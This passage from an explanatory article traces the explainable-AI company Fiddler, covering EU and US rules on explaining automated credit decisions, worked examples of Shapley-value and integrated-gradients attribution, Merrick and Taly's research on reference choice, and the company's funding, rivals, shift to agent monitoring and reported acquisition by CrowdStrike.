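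The Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) largely took the second view, as it announced in *Automated credit assessment*. The case began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The contract would have cost her 10 euros a month, and her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The court ruled that she could require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data (judgment quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). The explanation has to be clear enough for her to understand and challenge the decision, so handing over a complicated formula is not enough. If a company wants to protect a trade secret, it has to show the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interest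 against the customer's.

The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how much the result would have changed if the data about her had been different, which is very close to the fiddling that gave the company its name.

Fiddler turned out to be roughly right about the kind of explanation but wrong about "any", because the right under Article 15 covers only decisions made entirely by machine that have legal or similarly serious effects. It doesn't cover a shop's product recommendations, and a bank's decision can fall outside it if an employee really weighs the model's score first.

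The EU's AI Act of 2024 partly closes that gap. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, even if a human made the final choice. Checking a person's creditworthiness counts as high-risk. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. The Act originally set a start date of August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

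### The guidance for American banks

In the United States, Fiddler relied mainly on SR 11-7, guidance on models that the Federal Reserve and another bank regulator, the OCC, had issued in 2011. Banks were expected to have people independent of a model's developers check its design, to keep monitoring the model and to compare its predictions with what actually happened. As a result, Gade says on Datacast, before a bank can use a model, the developers write a report for a separate risk team on the algorithm, the inputs, the outputs and some sample predictions, which can take months. Fiddler argued that banks had designed this process for simpler models and would need new tools for black boxes. The argument was sound in 2019 because, although SR 11-7 did not require an explanation of every decision, an independent reviewer would have trouble judging the design of a model that nobody could interpret.

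On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which they expect to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also withdrew their 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that regulators will no longer criticise a bank just for departing from the guidance, but only if poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The regulators also plan to ask for comments on AI models, so more guidance may follow. For now, a company selling explanations to American banks can get less help from SR 26-2 than Fiddler got from SR 11-7 in 2019.

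The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Fiddler mentioned only in passing, imposes a firmer obligation because it is a statute, which the regulators could not withdraw along with their guidance. It entitles rejected applicants to the specific reasons, including customers refused a higher credit limit. The bank in Fiddler's example would have to give the older woman its reasons even if it could not interpret its model.

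## The first product, team and customers, and what followed

### How the engine worked

To get such reasons from Fiddler, a bank started with a model it had already trained. An undated Fiddler post lists four steps for connecting the model. The customer creates a project, which works like a folder, and uploads the data the model uses. The customer then adds a short template that specifies how Fiddler's software should load and run the model, and finally uploads the model's files.

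The software could then run the model as often as necessary. Vanian describes how it tested a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. The software changed a person's salary or other financial details and recorded each new prediction. This method doesn't require seeing inside the model, which is why customers could bring their own.

The bank can't see how much each feature contributed just from a long record of inputs and outputs. Gade says on Datacast that Fiddler developed its own methods to measure this, based on the Shapley value. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in the 1950s as a fair way to divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between two scores.

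Suppose a model uses only income and debt, and gives safer borrowers higher scores on a scale from 0 to 1. A refused applicant scores 0.30. The bank compares her with a reference applicant, who scores 0.70. The software starts with the reference applicant and swaps in the refused applicant's details:

| Income | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reference applicant's | Reference applicant's | 0.70 |
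| Refused applicant's | Reference applicant's | 0.50 |
| Reference applicant's | Refused applicant's | 0.60 |
| Refused applicant's | Refused applicant's | 0.30 |

Swapping income first lowers the score by 0.20, and swapping debt then lowers it by another 0.20. In the other order, swapping debt lowers the score by 0.10 and swapping income lowers it by 0.30, because a low income reduces this model's score more when debts are large. There is no reason to prefer either order, so the Shapley value averages each input's effect across the two. Income gets −0.25 and debt gets −0.15, which add up to the full difference of −0.40.

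The rule is the same for any number of features:

share of a feature = average, over all orders, of (score just after swapping it in − score just before)

Only this way of dividing the difference meets all four of these conditions. The shares add up to the whole difference. A feature that never affects the score gets nothing, and two features that always have the same effect get equal shares. If one model's score is the sum of two other models' scores, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in those two models.

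The drawback is the amount of calculation. Two features require four scores, but thirty would require more than a billion, so in practice the software estimates the average from a random sample of orders.

### Choosing the reference applicant

Suppose the bank instead compares the refused applicant with someone who has her low income and the first reference applicant's modest debt. This person scores 0.50 in the table. Income can't explain any of the difference between their scores because their incomes are the same, so income gets 0 and debt gets −0.20. Income was the main reason in the first comparison but isn't a reason in this one, even though the model and the refused applicant haven't changed.

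Both results are correct. The first explains why she scored lower than a better-paid applicant with less debt, and the second why she scored lower than someone with the same income. A bank that has to give her its specific reasons could therefore send her either of two different letters.

Two of Fiddler's data scientists studied this problem in the company's first year. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) showed that several popular methods based on the Shapley value gave different explanations of the same decision, even when calculated exactly. The methods differed in what they substituted for features not yet included in the calculation.

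Merrick and Taly give the example of a moving company whose model recommends every man and rejects every woman, however well they lift. In the company's data, all the good lifters are men. Merrick and Taly asked why the model had recommended a man who lifts well. SHAP, the best known of the methods, fills in missing features with values typical of people who share the known ones. If it starts with only the information that someone lifts well, it fills in "male", the score rises, and lifting gets credit for the increase. SHAP therefore gave lifting and sex equal shares of 0.05, although the model ignores lifting. A manager checking for discrimination would have been misled. KernelSHAP, a related method, fills in missing features from the data as a whole, and it correctly gave sex the full 0.10 and lifting nothing.

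Merrick and Taly proposed that whoever wants the explanation should choose the reference cases as part of the question. A student who wonders why grading software gave her essay a B+ should compare it with essays that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with all the essays.

They tried this on data from the lender Lending Club. Their model gave a borrower with a high income a 28 percent chance of default, which was too high for a loan. When they compared the borrower with all applicants, who averaged 14 percent, recently opened accounts added 10 points, while credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio added nothing. When they compared the borrower only with accepted applicants, who averaged 5 percent, recent accounts were still the largest factor at 11 points, but the other three features together added 7 points, almost a third of the 23-point gap, which the first comparison would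 have missed.

Averaging over many references can also hide a feature's effect. Another of their models predicted that people would rent 210 bicycles in one hour, and the time of day had an average share of only 3 rentals. Yet it had the largest share of any feature in more than 60 percent of the individual comparisons. The time of day raised the prediction compared with quiet hours and lowered it compared with busy ones, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Merrick and Taly also found that a sample of 100 comparisons was too small to tell whether the average share was positive or negative, and they recommended including a margin of error with explanations.

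Other researchers doubted that a better choice of reference was enough. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, a 2020 critique that cites Merrick and Taly, argues that such explanations generally fail to do what people want. Merrick and Taly would have agreed in part, since they concluded that the method's mathematical guarantees don't make an explanation relevant. Their paper is unusually frank for one from a company that sells explanations. It gave customers good reason to ask what the software had compared the decision with in any explanation, including Fiddler's.

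Gade told Datacast that one of Fiddler's explanation algorithms won a best paper award in 2020, but he didn't name the paper. He probably meant *The Explanation Game*, since Merrick and Taly presented it that August at CD-MAKE, a machine-learning conference. Gade's statement seems to be the only public source for the award.

### Ankur Taly and the early team

Fiddler's most prominent early hire was Ankur Taly. O'Reilly's *Ankur Taly* (2019), a conference biography, lists him as head of data science by September 2019, responsible for developing and promoting the company's explanation technology. He had a doctorate in computer science from Stanford and had published on computer security and programming languages before working on explanations at Google Brain, where he helped invent integrated gradients.

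That method works on neural networks and other models whose scores change smoothly. It relies on the gradient, which measures how quickly the score changes when one feature changes slightly. The gradient for the refused applicant alone can be misleading. If her debts are already so large that a little more makes no difference, her debt gradient is zero, even though debt may be the reason for the refusal. Integrated gradients therefore moves from the reference applicant to the refused one in a straight line, changing all the features together, and adds up each feature's effect along the way:

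share of feature *i* = (*x*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ(*r* + *t*(*x* − *r*)) d*t*

Here *f* is the model, *x* the refused applicant and *r* the reference applicant, and *t* runs from 0 to 1 along the line. The scores in the table fit the formula 0.70 − 0.20*i* − 0.10*d* − 0.10*id*, where *i* and *d* measure how far income and debt have moved towards the refused applicant's values. The gradient for income goes from −0.20 at the start of the line to −0.30 at the end, because debt has risen too, and averages −0.25. The gradient for debt goes from −0.10 to −0.20 and averages −0.15. These averages are the same as the shares found before. The two methods don't always agree, but integrated gradients is much faster because it doesn't need every combination of features.

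The post that describes how to connect a model also demonstrates the method. Taly wrote it with Aalok Shanbhag, a data scientist at Fiddler, and Narine Kokhlikyan of Facebook, whose team had released Captum, a free collection of explanation methods. They trained a model to recognise toxic comments, using 160,000 comments from Wikipedia discussions, and it correctly classified 96 percent of the comments held back for testing. They then gave it the sentence "that man is so silly". The method attributed the largest share of the toxicity score to "silly", as it should, but it also attributed some to "man".

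To find out why, they changed "man" to "boy", and the share went up. They then searched the data and found that about a third of the comments containing "boy" were toxic, compared with about a seventh of those containing "man". The model had probably learned to treat both words as slightly toxic, though they warned that this wasn't proof.

Luke Merrick, Taly's co-author, was a data scientist at Fiddler by 2019. He had studied at the University of Virginia and worked in quantitative finance and insurance technology, according to AI Council's *Luke Merrick*. That experience was useful to a company that wanted banks as customers. In *Explaining AI*, the slides for a conference talk, Merrick said that explanations are themselves models. An explanation simplifies the model it describes, so it can also be wrong.

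Anusha Sethuraman, who ran product marketing, later became head of marketing and hosted a conversation with the journalist Karen Hao at Fiddler's fourth summit on explainable AI. Other early employees came from companies such as Lyft, Nutanix, Twitter and Pinterest, but Fiddler did not name these employees when it announced its funding in September 2019.

Gade admits that he made hiring mistakes. He told Datacast that he looks for competence, attitude and passion, and that the company got into trouble when it focused on competence and neglected the other two. Some people had exceptional ability but didn't fit in. He came to think that hunger and belief in the mission can matter more than experience in a start-up, since a driven person can learn the skills. He gives no names or numbers, and this belief is convenient for a small company that can't easily attract the most experienced people.

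### First customers, new money and free rivals

Unlike many start-ups, Fiddler discussed its product publicly before it was ready, because few companies were looking for explainable AI and Fiddler had to persuade them that they needed it. Its data scientists wrote articles, and Gade gave talks, including one on fairness at an O'Reilly and Cloudera conference in San Francisco in March 2019.

He also flew to New York often, since finance was the company's main market. There he met machine-learning teams, asked about their problems and gave them unfinished versions to try. Early users like these are called design partners because their comments help shape the product. Gade doesn't name the New York firms, but says he was asking them for time, not money, at this stage. His investors introduced him to more companies, as did former colleagues who now led machine-learning teams elsewhere.

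In September 2019 Fiddler raised $10.2 million in its Series A, the round that usually follows seed funding, bringing its total to $13.2 million. Lightspeed again led the investment, this time with the venture firm Lux Capital, and Haystack and Bloomberg Beta also invested more. Bilal Zuberi of Lux planned to join the board. In Lux Capital's *Explaining the future with Fiddler Labs*, he and Brandon Reeves compared Fiddler with AppDynamics and New Relic, whose software shows companies how well their ordinary applications are running. They expected companies to need similar software for machine learning.

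It isn't clear how many paying customers Fiddler had by then. Fiddler announced that it had customers among both large companies and start-ups. But VentureBeat reported that several Fortune 500 businesses, mostly in finance, were running "proofs of concept", or trials of the product, and that Fiddler didn't expect a general release until the next year. Most of the large customers were probably still at the trial stage. One publicly named early customer was Hired, an online job marketplace.

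These customers could already get explanation tools free. IBM had released AI Explainability 360, a collection of methods, a month before Fiddler's announcement. Microsoft offered InterpretML, and Google had the What-If Tool, which let people edit an input and watch the prediction change, much like the feature that gave Fiddler its name. Since Fiddler couldn't charge for the basic idea, it could instead charge for making the methods work with a bank's existing models and data, and for showing the results to people who don't write code.

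Gade later told Turck that most customers had been trying to adapt software designed for other purposes, such as Splunk, which monitors computer systems. They wrote their own code to calculate explanations and check for changes in the data, until this took more effort than it was worth. If so, Fiddler's hardest competitor was often the customer's own engineering team. By 2021 IBM, Microsoft and Google were selling similar tools, and Vanian noted that their advantage was having more customers and a longer history of selling AI services.

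Gade conceded to Vanian that even with his tools, it was still often hard to explain how AI systems make their predictions. One obstacle was missing data. If a bank has removed race from its records to protect privacy, for example, it can't easily test whether its model works worse for people of colour. Varying the inputs won't help, because the software can only vary data the bank has kept.

### From models to AI agents

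Fiddler gradually focused more on monitoring. Gade told Turck in 2022 that nobody had been meeting the need to check models already in use. He now called the product "model performance management", after the kind of software that AppDynamics and New Relic sold. He demonstrated it on a model that predicted which customers would leave. An alert showed that the data had drifted. Most customers in the training data had used one or two products, but many new ones used three or four. Gade traced the change to Hawaii, where the model was also much less accurate.

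By 2026 Fiddler was selling software for AI agents. Developers used it to test an agent before launch and to find the step where its reasoning had gone wrong, according to Deutscher (2026), in *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*. After launch, Fiddler's own models blocked harmful prompts and answers.

On 3 November 2026, CrowdStrike announced that it had agreed to buy Fiddler, in a release carried by Targeted News Service that did not disclose the price. *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode, adding AI observability and testing* (Otto, 2026) cites Wall Street Journal figures of $400 million for Fiddler and $95 million for Dreadnode, which tests AI systems by attacking them. CrowdStrike plans to pay mostly in cash and sell Fiddler's software as Falcon Observe. It expects to complete the purchase in the quarter ending in January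 2027, and no completion had been reported by early December.
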